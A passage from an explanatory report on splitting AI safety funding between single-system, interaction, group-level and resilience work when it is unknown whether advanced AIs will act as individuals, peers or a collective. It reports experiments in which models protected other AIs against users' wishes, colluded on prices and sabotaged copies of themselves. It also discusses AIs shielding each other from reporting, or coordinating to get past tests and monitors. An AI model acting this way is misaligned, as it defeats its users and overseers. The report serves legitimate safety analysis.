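# Choosing AI safety investments when it is unknown whether advanced AIs will act as individuals, peers or a collective

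## The funding decision and the background it needs

AI safety research is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and to limit the damage when they do not. Companies, governments and charitable foundations fund it, and they must divide limited money between projects based on different assumptions about what advanced AI will be like. Some researchers study a single AI system by itself, while others study how several systems interact or how a large population of them behaves as a whole. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, offers several methods for dividing the money, which sometimes give different answers.

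A foundation might receive applications from three teams in a single funding round. The first wants to test whether a model conceals its intentions from its overseers. The second wants to design protocols that stop AI agents (programs that act on their own towards a goal) from cheating one another when they trade. The third wants to find out whether thousands of copies of a model can drift into a joint course of action that no copy shows when tested alone. This report calls these single-system work, interaction work and group-level work, respectively. The foundation could also spend the money on general resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb failures whatever kind of AI caused them. Its budget is fixed and cannot cover all four, and the board has to decide before anyone knows which kind of behaviour will matter.

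Funders already face versions of this choice. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) offers up to $10 million from the company and its partners for research on how large populations of agents behave as a group. The company says it had concentrated on individual models for the previous decade. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* allows grants of up to $1 million, so ten of the largest would use up the whole sum. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has committed $160 million to one organisation for research on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of that depends on hiring and computing needs.

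Two announcements are too few to represent the field, and alignment researchers may also work on more than single systems. Still, the gap is consistent with a complaint by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) in *Distributional AGI Safety* that safety researchers have mostly worked on safeguarding individual systems, assuming that general intelligence will eventually arrive in one monolithic AI. It might instead appear first in groups of less capable agents with complementary skills, and they think the field has given that possibility far too little attention.

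Expert agreement on priorities does not settle how to divide the money either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists adversarial testing of agents working together and monitoring of collections of deployed agents alongside evaluations of single systems. It also makes societal resilience a separate pillar of the agenda, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A funder can learn from this list what deserves money, but not how to split a budget that will not cover all of it. The paper also reports that multi-agent practices are among the less mature ones, but this does not help much, because it could mean either that each dollar would achieve more there or that nobody yet knows how to spend it well.

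### Three scenarios, and why they are worse than an uncertain date

The board does not know which of three scenarios will occur. In the individuals scenario, advanced AIs pursue their tasks or goals separately, without coordinating. In the peers scenario, they remain distinct agents with their own goals but bargain with, help or protect one another. In the collective scenario, many AI instances (running copies of a model) or different models behave as a single agent, with goals best ascribed to the group.

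Most discussion of uncertainty about AI concerns dates and capabilities, not whether advanced AIs will act as individuals, peers or a collective. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. As of early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts had a median of 2047 for a related milestone, 13 years earlier than the median in the previous survey.

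Such a wide spread of possible arrival dates mostly affects when the work has to be ready. A test for concealed intentions would serve the same purpose whether the system arrives in 2031 or 2047, and a funder who is unsure of the date can begin with whatever takes longest to develop. However, Sarma and colleagues point out that under the shortest credible timelines, much of the research they discuss would come too late to be useful. Late work wastes money but seldom makes the danger worse.

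Safety work that assumes the wrong scenario can increase risk. Casper and colleagues say frontier developers increasingly use one AI to check another's output, even in safety evaluations. The second AI is a real check in the individuals scenario. But in the collective scenario both AIs belong to the same agent, so the check provides little protection, and a company may release a system it would have held back if it had known this. Work on how AIs interact carries a similar risk. A protocol that lets AIs make binding deals should reduce conflict between them, but it could also help them keep a deal to act against their human overseers. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists both conflict and collusion among the risks of interacting agents. How large these harms would be remains an open question, but because they are possible, a funder cannot assume every safety project does at least some good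 in every scenario.

Current AI deployments are only weak evidence about which scenario to expect. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, most multi-agent deployments today are teams of agents run by a single actor, and more complex mixtures of agents from different actors are only beginning to appear. When a company has set up a team of agents to cooperate on a task, we can learn little from it about whether those agents would cooperate without being asked.

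### Deep uncertainty and the terms of the choice

A life insurer does not know which customers will die this year, but mortality tables give her a good estimate of how many will, so she can set her premiums accordingly. Economists call this risk, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known.

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the odds of the outcomes or the right model of how actions lead to them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, adds a third possible source, disagreement about how to value the outcomes. The foundation's case leaves this out by assuming that everyone on the board simply wants less risk from AI, although members of real boards sometimes value outcomes differently.

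Both of the other conditions apply. The board has no past transitions to advanced AI from which to estimate the odds of the three scenarios. Its model of cause and effect is also in doubt, since Google DeepMind concedes that researchers lack the tools to predict or measure the sudden changes in collective behaviour that may occur in large groups of agents. If nobody can tell when a group starts to behave differently from its members, the board cannot know how much testing the members improves safety.

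If probability is a degree of belief, a funder acting alone can always put her own numbers on the scenarios, however thin the evidence, and use them to choose. But suppose (the figures are invented) that one board member gives the collective scenario a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 50. Each can rank the applicants, but their rankings may well differ, and neither has a track record that would persuade the other. The dispute over AI timelines suggests that more discussion would not necessarily help. Sarma and colleagues note that even people who share a training, an employer and a body of evidence often end up far apart on when advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be.

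Comparing methods requires four more terms. A future is one complete set of assumptions about how things turn out, such as one run of a simulation. In one future, three companies might run most of the world's agents in 2033, copies of a single model might exchange messages that nobody reads, and overseers might catch half of all attempts at deception. Changing any of these details gives a different future. A scenario is a class of futures defined by a few shared conditions. The collective scenario includes every future in which many AIs behave as one agent, regardless of the dates, companies and levels of oversight involved.

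An option is anything the decision-maker could choose, here one of the four kinds of work or a mixture of them. A payoff is how much good an investment does in a given scenario. For a fixed budget, one can express it in points of risk reduction, and it can be negative, as the example of the useless checker shows. Four investments and three scenarios make a table of twelve payoffs. A single number in each cell is a simplification, because an investment's payoff will vary across the possible futures within a scenario.

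### Agreeing on assumptions, or agreeing on decisions

The board could proceed in two broad ways. One is to agree first on a model of what each kind of work achieves and on a probability for each scenario. The members then usually calculate each option's expected value, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by the probability of each scenario. They rank the options by expected value and fund from the top of the list. RAND calls this approach "predict-then-act".

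The other way is to begin with the decision, as in Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method developed at RAND. The board takes a plan that somebody favours, such as putting nearly everything into single-system work, and its analysts test it in as many futures as they can to find the conditions under which it does badly. The board then changes the plan or knowingly accepts the weakness. Members don't have to agree on the odds first. A member who expects isolated AIs and a member who expects a collective can support the same plan for different reasons, which is why practitioners speak of agreeing on decisions instead of assumptions.

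Critics of the first approach say it fails predictably when uncertainty is deep. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) says that either the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they agree and the plan breaks when the assumptions prove wrong. The approach also lets anyone who dislikes a proposal attack the forecast behind it without discussing the proposal itself.

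These criticisms are fair, but they come from people who favour the alternative, and it is easy to overstate what the alternative avoids. Analysts still have to build a model that turns a plan and a future into a result, and choose which futures to try. If they leave out a future, they won't learn whether a plan fails in it. The board also still has to judge likelihood. If the analysts find that a plan fails when, say, copies of a model can communicate unseen, the board must decide whether that condition is plausible enough to spend money on. Practitioners of RDM accept this, and sometimes compare several rival probability estimates to see whether the choice depends on them. RDM moves the argument about odds to the end of the analysis and can leave less to argue about. The board can skip the argument if the same plan does well under every estimate considered.

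Another difference is where the scenarios come from. RDM studies usually define scenarios after running the simulations, using a statistical search to find the few conditions that the failures have in common. The individuals, peers and collective scenarios come from people's prior ideas about what AIs might be like. It is unclear whether the failure of a safety plan depends on which of these scenarios occurs, or on something more mundane, such as whether overseers can read the messages that agents send each other.

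### From Wald and Savage to RDM

Rules for choosing without odds are older than the computers that RDM depends on. The statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage proposed the best known of them around 1950. Wald's rule is to choose the option whose worst payoff is the least bad. Savage's rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same scenario. Both rules require only a table of payoffs. They are cautious, since a single bad scenario can rule out an option that does well in all the others, and they take the list of options as given.

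RAND encountered the problem in the early 1980s, when it was putting a great deal of effort into computer simulations of combat and its staff disagreed about what such models were good for. In April 1982, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set out on a two-month voyage to take them back. Both sides' forces were public knowledge, and the sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war while the ships were still at sea. The modellers declined because their simulations were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what a model's insight could be worth if nobody trusted its predictions.

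In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND argued that some models combine the known facts into a validated stand-in for the real world and can be used for prediction. Where no such stand-in is possible, a researcher can still use what he called exploratory modelling, which means running a model many times under different assumptions to see what follows from each.

Robalino and Lempert used this approach in an early climate study, published in 2000, to examine whether governments should use carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both or neither. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, and they searched for combinations of inputs that differed as much as possible while remaining consistent with the evidence. This gave them 1,611 possible futures. All of them reproduced the historical record from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century differed by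 as much as a factor of ten. Despite this uncertainty, Robalino and Lempert could compare the policies, and they found that combining taxes and subsidies performed well across a wide range of the futures.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes set out RDM as a general method in the 2003 RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Popper, Lempert and Bankes presented it in *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (2006) as a way for leaders to avoid paralysis when scientists cannot make definitive predictions. RAND has since used the method in water planning, energy and coastal resilience. In December 2015, researchers founded a professional society for the wider family of methods that includes RDM.

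Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, now makes a larger claim for these methods. He argues that after 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity, some transformation of society is inevitable and is sure to surprise experts and decision-makers alike. He thinks advice built on predictions can then undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. He would have experts use several models at once, expect to learn as they go, and work out robust plans with the people affected. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, Lempert (2025) holds that society needs experts more than ever, because unaided intuition will fail. Lempert is one of the method's inventors, and he is arguing about what the methods could do for public debate. Practitioners still list a fuller evaluation of how well RDM works as future work.

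AI looks like a natural case for such methods, and several people have said so. Mengesha recommends RDM for the governance of frontier AI, and the forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* recommends it for AI strategy. Searches up to December 2026 found such proposals but no full study of how to divide safety money among the individuals, peers and collective scenarios. Such a study would need a model that converts spending on each kind of work into a change in risk, and the field does not seem to have an accepted one. For now, anyone who fills in the foundation's twelve payoffs has to invent them. The board can use invented numbers to see how the methods behave and where they disagree, but not to decide which team to fund.

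## Isolated individuals, cooperating peers or a collective

The columns of a payoff table need clear definitions, even when the payoffs are invented. Suppose a thousand copies of one model work on a single project. One board member may call them a collective, while another sees a thousand individuals that happen to run the same software. The two would enter different payoffs even if they agreed about everything the copies do. Most of this ambiguity disappears if each column specifies whether the AIs share goals, whether they coordinate, and whether each treats what happens to the others as mattering to it.

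Two AIs share a goal when the same state of the world would satisfy both. Identical instructions do not guarantee this. Two trading agents each told to maximise their own profits have opposed goals, because a dollar that goes to one cannot go to the other. Two agents told to cure a disease share a goal, because either would be satisfied if the other succeeded.

AIs coordinate when they fit their actions together to get a result that each prefers to what it would get by acting separately. Acting alike is not enough. Two thermostats in the same house may switch on at the same moment because the evening is cold, but each would do so even if the other were unplugged. Reacting to one another is not enough either, because enemies in a war do that without coordinating.

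What happens to one AI matters to another if the second AI will give something up to change it, such as speed or success at its own task. The second AI's reasons may be selfish, so this includes protecting a useful trading partner as well as protecting a stranger.

| Scenario | Do they share goals? | Do they coordinate? | Does what happens to the others matter to each? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
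| Individuals | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Peers | In part at most | Usually | Usually |
| Collective | Yes | Yes | Only as far as it affects the group's goal |

AIs count as peers only if they coordinate with one another, care about one another, or both. AIs that do neither are individuals.

The last column implies that loyalty between two AIs points to peers more than to a collective. Peers protect particular others, while a member of a collective may let another member be destroyed, or accept its own destruction, if this serves the group's goal. However, a collective will also protect the members it needs.

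### Four hard cases

A thousand identical copies of a model could all make the same choice, even on separate machines with no way to exchange messages. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes small-scale versions of this. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their working copy of the code. In another test, agents had to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no way to agree on who went first. They flooded the system with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117.

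A single agent controlling all the requests would have no reason to crowd itself out. These agents were individuals with the same habits. That can still be dangerous, because when one copy makes a mistake, most of the others will make it too.

The case is harder if the copies know about each other. A copy may then reason that the others will decide whatever it decides, and choose as if for all thousand. Copies that reason this way coordinate without sending messages, and if they also share a goal, they are a collective. An observer who sees only the thousand identical choices cannot tell whether the copies reasoned this way or each chose without considering the others. To find out, she would have to convince a copy that it was alone, or that the others ran on a different model, and see whether its choice changed.

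A market of specialised agents is easier to classify. One agent translates contracts, another checks tax law, a third books freight, and they buy services from one another. They are peers because they have their own goals and bargain with each other. The market may accomplish things that no member could, but it doesn't need goals of its own to do so.

Collusion makes peers a little harder to distinguish from a collective. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, each aiming to maximise its own profit and all paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The agents in such a cartel are still peers, because each would gain by undercutting the others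 if it could do so unnoticed. They would become a collective if they aimed to maximise their combined profit, regardless of which agent earned it.

A team under one orchestrating model, which splits up a job and gives the parts to helpers, could equally be described as a collective or as one individual with a large staff. The helpers share a goal because the orchestrator gave it to them, they coordinate through the orchestrator, and losing a helper matters only because some work is then missing. All three features fit a collective. We can tell which description is right only when the orchestrator fails or gives a bad order. If the helpers stop, the goal belonged to the orchestrator or to the person instructing it. If they reassign the work among themselves and carry on, the goal has become the group's.

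Finally, two AIs from different companies might protect each other, for instance by each declining to report the other's misconduct. They may not need any contact to do this. Even if both want AIs to go on running, that is only one of their many goals, so they are peers rather than a collective, like two countries with a defence treaty.

### How many agents are there?

All of these cases assume that we can tell where one AI ends and the next begins. This is easy with people, because a person's body, memory and goals stay together. It is harder with some plants. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. A forester can reasonably call each trunk a tree, because felling one leaves the others standing, but a biologist can just as reasonably call the whole grove one organism.

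The Pando argument is that AIs resemble the grove more than they resemble people. "The AI" can mean the trained weights that all copies of a model share, a single running instance, the character that appears across many conversations, or a larger system that calls on several models. Whether an AI is trying to preserve itself may depend on which of these is meant, since an instance ends with its conversation while the weights remain. People who assume that AIs have human-like individuality may credit an instance with more stable goals than it has, and may also overlook how easily instances with the same training can act together.

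The three scenarios differ in their facts, not just in how they are described. A forester and a biologist can disagree about the number of organisms in Pando, but they will agree on how many trunks die if a disease gets into the roots. Similarly, whether copies of an AI respond to one another, or whether a fault in one is present in all, is a matter of fact. Still, "how many AIs are there?" is a bad question until somebody says what the count is for.

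Lawyers need to count AIs to assign blame. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI improve her internet connection. The AI creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models, sends many small, cheap agents to probe the neighbourhood's networks, and works with the device that runs her home. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because something in this arrangement has used a defence contractor's network. The original AI and its copies might count as one agent or as eighteen. The small agents, which no longer exist, might have been agents in their own right or only parts of the larger ones.

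Arbel and his co-authors distinguish thin identification, which ties each AI action to a human who can answer for it, from thick identification, which sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. Thick identification is meant to let a penalty fall on the unit that misbehaved and give it a reason to stop. The funder's question calls for thick identification, because even a complete register of owners would show the board who had deployed each agent but not whether the agents were acting together.

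Philosophers have argued for decades about when a group is such a unit. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes Christian List's account, which builds on his earlier work with Philip Pettit, as the most systematic recent one. For List, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. An agent in this sense does not need a single body, and List thinks that firms, courts and states can meet the conditions. He also thinks that we cannot make sense of what they do without treating them as pursuing goals.

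Simple voting can give a group a view that its members do not hold, and cases of this kind are central to List and Pettit's theory. In an invented example, three AIs decide whether to release a piece of software, and all agree to release it only if the code is secure and the tests were adequate.

| | Is the code secure? | Were the tests adequate? | Release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
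| Second AI | Yes | No | No |
| Third AI | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on each condition and then applies the rule, it releases the software, although two of its three members think it should not. An evaluator who questioned the members one by one would expect the group not to release it.

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez raised what Fourie considers the strongest sustained objection to group agency. Velasquez argues that a group's actions always originate in its members, and that only the members literally have intentions, because only they have minds. Saying that a corporation intends something is, in his view, an analogy or a legal convenience. His argument does not apply straightforwardly to AIs, because whether they have minds in his sense is a separate question.

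This dispute matters less to a funder than one might expect, because the software in the example is still released even if the group has no intentions of its own. Velasquez could correctly reply that studying the members together with their voting rule would have predicted this, but research on single systems normally leaves that rule out. The collective scenario requires only that, for some populations of AIs, we predict behaviour better by ascribing a goal to the group than by examining the members separately.

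### When the scenarios exclude one another

A single population of AIs cannot fit two of the three descriptions at the same time and for the same behaviour, because it cannot both coordinate and not coordinate. The scenarios can coexist if they apply to different populations, times or behaviours.

AI populations may differ from one another. For example, a bank's agents might work as a collective while a million household assistants never deal with one another. One scenario can also contain another. Arbel and his co-authors propose a new kind of corporation that humans would own and AIs would run, and they expect the AIs in charge of one to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. In an economy of such corporations, each would be run by something like a collective and would bargain with the others as a peer. The same agents may also behave differently on different issues, for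 example by competing hard on price but all resisting outside monitoring.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will move from prompting models to cooperate to training them to do so, which could turn isolated individuals into peers or a collective within a few product generations.

A board member who gives the collective scenario a probability of 30 per cent could mean that 30 per cent of AIs will behave this way, that there is a 30 per cent chance that all of them will, or that there is a 30 per cent chance that a collective will appear at some point before 2040. On the last reading, the probabilities of the three scenarios can add up to more than one, because all three could occur at different times. The board could avoid this ambiguity by defining a scenario as the pattern that accounts for most of the danger from the most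 capable AIs over a stated period. It would then assign mixed cases to whichever pattern contributes most. This loses some information, which a board could keep by adding a mixed scenario as a fourth column.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may appear first in a group of agents. Tomašev and colleagues call this possibility the "patchwork AGI hypothesis".

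In one example, four agents combine their skills and tools to produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first agent divides up the job, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures from the filings, and the fourth runs the calculations. The first then writes up the results.

Their case against a single system is mainly economic. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if its price falls, a specialised model may still be slightly cheaper. Demand therefore supports many specialised models, along with software that sends each task to the right one. Common protocols that let agents find and hire one another then reduce the cost of combining them. General intelligence would emerge from this economy without anyone having to decide to build it, and people might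 not notice it for a while.

Part of the argument is weaker now than when Tomašev and colleagues made it in December 2025. They pointed out that no single model had convincingly covered the whole range of human skills, and that most could manage only software tasks of less than three hours. Models have improved a great deal since, and a model with fewer gaps benefits less from working with other models. The point about cost still holds, because a cheap specialist can undercut even a model with no gaps.

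A more serious difficulty is that coordination also brings losses. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four environments in which simulated users shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. The users wanted different things, so the study did not directly test specialists dividing up a common task. But it suggests that a business could lose what it saves on models when it tries to get them to work together. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this, and expect the network to remain sparse for as long as agents are expensive to deploy and connect.

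Even if the hypothesis is right, it still leaves the board with two columns. Tomašev and colleagues describe some groups that resemble firms, with goals distinct from those of their members, and others that resemble financial markets, where prices combine separate decisions. The first kind is a collective and the second is a population of peers. The economic argument is a fairly good reason to doubt the individuals scenario, but it gives little indication of which of the other two would replace it.

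### How present AIs treat copies and strangers

Experiments on existing models might help to distinguish peers from a collective. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports tests of eight leading models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The experimenters gave each model a task and told it about its past dealings with another AI. Nobody asked the models to protect the other AI, but all eight did so against their users' wishes, at rates of up to 99 per cent in some conditions. They protected even AIs that they recognised as uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more often.

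This favours the peers scenario, particularly because the protection depended on past cooperation. Members of a collective would have no obvious reason to protect one another according to how well they had cooperated. However, 99 per cent is the top of a range, not an average, and the protection went in one direction, from a model to an AI that it had only read about. A model can also learn from human writing that loyal characters protect their colleagues, and act like one when a prompt describes a similar situation. If so, the behaviour might disappear in ordinary work or be just as dangerous there, and we cannot determine which from this experiment.

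Copies of the same model can also work against one another. Anthropic had three instances of one model translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Over four hours, instances of every model tested came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce that all three instances accepted. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one instance imposing its will by force or never settled.

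This is hard to reconcile with the idea that copies form a collective simply because they are copies. These instances had identical weights but did not share a goal once their instructions conflicted. The truces look like cooperation between peers. But the experimenters wrote the conflict into the tasks, and copies with compatible tasks might never discover that they were agents with separate goals.

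Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, asked more directly whether a model behaves differently towards itself. They used the public goods game, which economists use to measure cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points and choose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. A player who contributes *C* points when the two contributions total *T* therefore earns

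(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T* / 2.

If the other player's choice is fixed, a player who adds one more point to the pool gets back 0.8, a loss of 0.2. If the other player is a copy that will certainly make the same choice, the pool grows by two points and each player gets back 1.6 for the one she gave up, a gain of 0.6. Self-interested players who treat the other's choice as fixed therefore contribute nothing and earn 10 points a round, while those who expect it to match their own contribute everything and earn 16. The game can therefore be used to test for the harder version of the thousand copies.

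Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They instructed each model to pursue the common good, pursue its own payoff, or simply follow the rules, and ran 100 games for every combination. They told each model that it was playing another AI agent in half of the games and, falsely, that it was playing itself in the other half.

The name changed average contributions by up to about four points out of ten. Models instructed to be selfish gave more when told they were playing themselves, as the second way of reasoning would predict. But three of the four models gave less when told this if their instructions were to pursue the common good, which that reasoning cannot explain. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. The effect shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models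 whom they faced and no longer asked for reasons. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 then mostly gave less when told they were playing themselves, whatever their instructions.

In a third study, each model actually played against three other instances of itself. Sonnet 4 with instructions to pursue the common good now contributed up to 2.5 points more when told this, while GPT-4o showed no significant change. A collective would presumably have contributed everything in all of these conditions, and strict individuals would have ignored the name. The four models did neither consistently. All four date from 2025 or earlier, and they played for points that had no consequences.

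A much larger comparison suggests that no single answer holds for AIs in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers more than 820,000 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models competed similarly, and they also behaved similarly in games that only required them to match each other's choices. They differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent, compared with an average of around 37 per cent for people who play the game once.

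A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size did, but cooperation rates changed sharply between older and newer models from the same developer. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Google's rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgrades its agents could therefore unintentionally change them from something like peers to something like individuals, or the reverse.

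The exact cooperation rates may be misleading. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent had defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on which opponents it played. Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only against simple programmed strategies, with one trial for each combination, whereas the smaller models also played one another. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even with a cooperative opponent, so the difference between it and Opus 4.6 is real, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

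A high rate of cooperation also does not show that the other player matters to a model. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more often than not in the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. A purely self-interested player would do the same. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. This may reflect some regard for the other player, but Affonso could not rule out that the model had only failed to reason through the end of the game.

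*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) is weak evidence that AIs form groups, although its experiment seems to show groups forming. Seven small language models competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back, and it scored a point if it guessed correctly whether there would be room. Within about 50 rounds, the agents typically split into two opposing factions of three, with one agent on its own. They split according to whether they tended to follow their model's forecast or act against it, and one agent joined a faction of models from another developer's family instead of joining its own sibling.

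When the resource could serve only two agents, factions reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points because they prevented all seven agents from trying to use it at once. When the resource was plentiful, factions made things slightly worse. These results show what groups do once they exist, but Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves. In the experiment, a separate piece of code handled the grouping. It tracked each agent's loyalty and moved the agent to a faction that suited it better when loyalty ran low. The models were also tiny and old, and they only predicted the next number in a list. The factions are therefore not evidence that advanced AIs will act as peers or as a collective.

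### Large teams

The most impressive cases of AIs acting as one come from teams that people set up for that purpose. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens had needed 11 days, a purpose-built platform and a researcher to direct it. The new team received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the usual route, some lemmas from the earlier proof and a shared database. Nobody told the agents how to organise themselves, beyond making one the lead and the other 999 helpers. They used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

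Judged by the three questions, this team is close to a collective. Its members shared one goal, coordinated on a large scale, and pursued nothing separate of their own. The team is also some evidence against the patchwork hypothesis, because it consisted of 1,000 copies of one general model rather than specialists with complementary skills. But the goal and the hierarchy both came from the prompt, and the lead received 19 automatic reminders to keep going. Nothing in the run set a helper's interests against the team's, so it could not show whether the agents would have kept working together if those interests had conflicted.

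A common goal does not guarantee teamwork, either. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game together. Agents running two older models edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and they abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mainly by leaving one another's files alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted. The proof may have gone well partly because this kind of mathematics divides into pieces that a computer can check one at a time.

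Coordination that nobody asked for would be better evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to work in isolation, began to coordinate, and some of them risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. One would expect such sacrifices from a collective, but the agents faced similar tasks and could use what the others learned, so peers who expected favours in return might have behaved the same way. To tell the two apart, someone would have to observe agents that could help the group only by giving up something they had no prospect of recovering. Developers' routine tests are unlikely to provide this evidence, since current evaluations fail to measure what AIs can do, or are inclined to do, in groups, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's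 *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

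## What each kind of safety work achieves in each scenario

The board needs to know how each kind of work reduces risk, and which assumptions about AI behaviour it depends on, to fill in the payoff table. Work that depends on a false assumption usually has some value, but it may achieve much less than its funders expected, and some of it can do harm.

Published research agendas divide the field differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* groups research into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. These categories mostly follow the life of an AI system from design to use, so work on one AI and work on many appear together. For example, the paper puts trustworthy dealings between agents under development and tracking agents across the economy under resilience. The contributors acknowledge that they do not all agree on how to prioritise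 the topics.

The four layers of defence that Tomašev and colleagues propose for an economy of AI agents are closer to the foundation's four options.

| Defence layer | Examples | Closest investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market design | Agent identities tied to legal owners, reputation systems, deposits that a cheating agent loses | Interaction work |
| Baseline agent safety | Training and testing each agent, reliable ways to shut it down | Single-system work |
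| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of agents' dealings, detection of tightly connected groups | Group-level work |
| Regulatory mechanisms | Liability, insurance, international standards | General resilience |

The four layers match the kinds of safety work only loosely. Market design also includes automatic halts for a whole population of agents, which is group-level work, and liability rules prevent accidents as well as compensate for them. Tomašev and his co-authors want all four layers because no single measure is likely to be enough, but they add that the layers give robust protection only if they mostly fail for different reasons. A collective could break this condition, because AIs that secretly act as one might get past both the tests of individual agents and the rules for trade between them.

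*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies what can go wrong between AIs. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though all of them could gain. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as price-fixing between competitors. The classification leaves out anything a single AI could do in much the same way, so it mainly concerns peers and collectives.

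### Single-system work

Developers decide how a model should behave, train it to behave that way, and then try to make it fail. They may also examine its internals or read the reasoning it writes before it acts. In the individuals scenario, this work directly addresses the source of harm, which is the conduct of separate AIs. It is also efficient, because a correction to a model's weights applies to every copy that runs on the new version.

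In the peers scenario, AIs that are each safe when tested alone are often unsafe as a population. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI perfectly aligned with its user can still come into conflict with an AI that serves somebody else. If two companies are in a price war, for example, their obedient agents will fight it for them, possibly faster than the companies would have.

Training can even improve each AI by its own standard while making the pair worse at coordinating. Hammond and his colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which tell them to pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards, although each had learned its own rule correctly. The models are old and the researchers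 chose the clash deliberately, but the problem does not depend on weak models, since two competent drivers who have learned different rules will also block the road.

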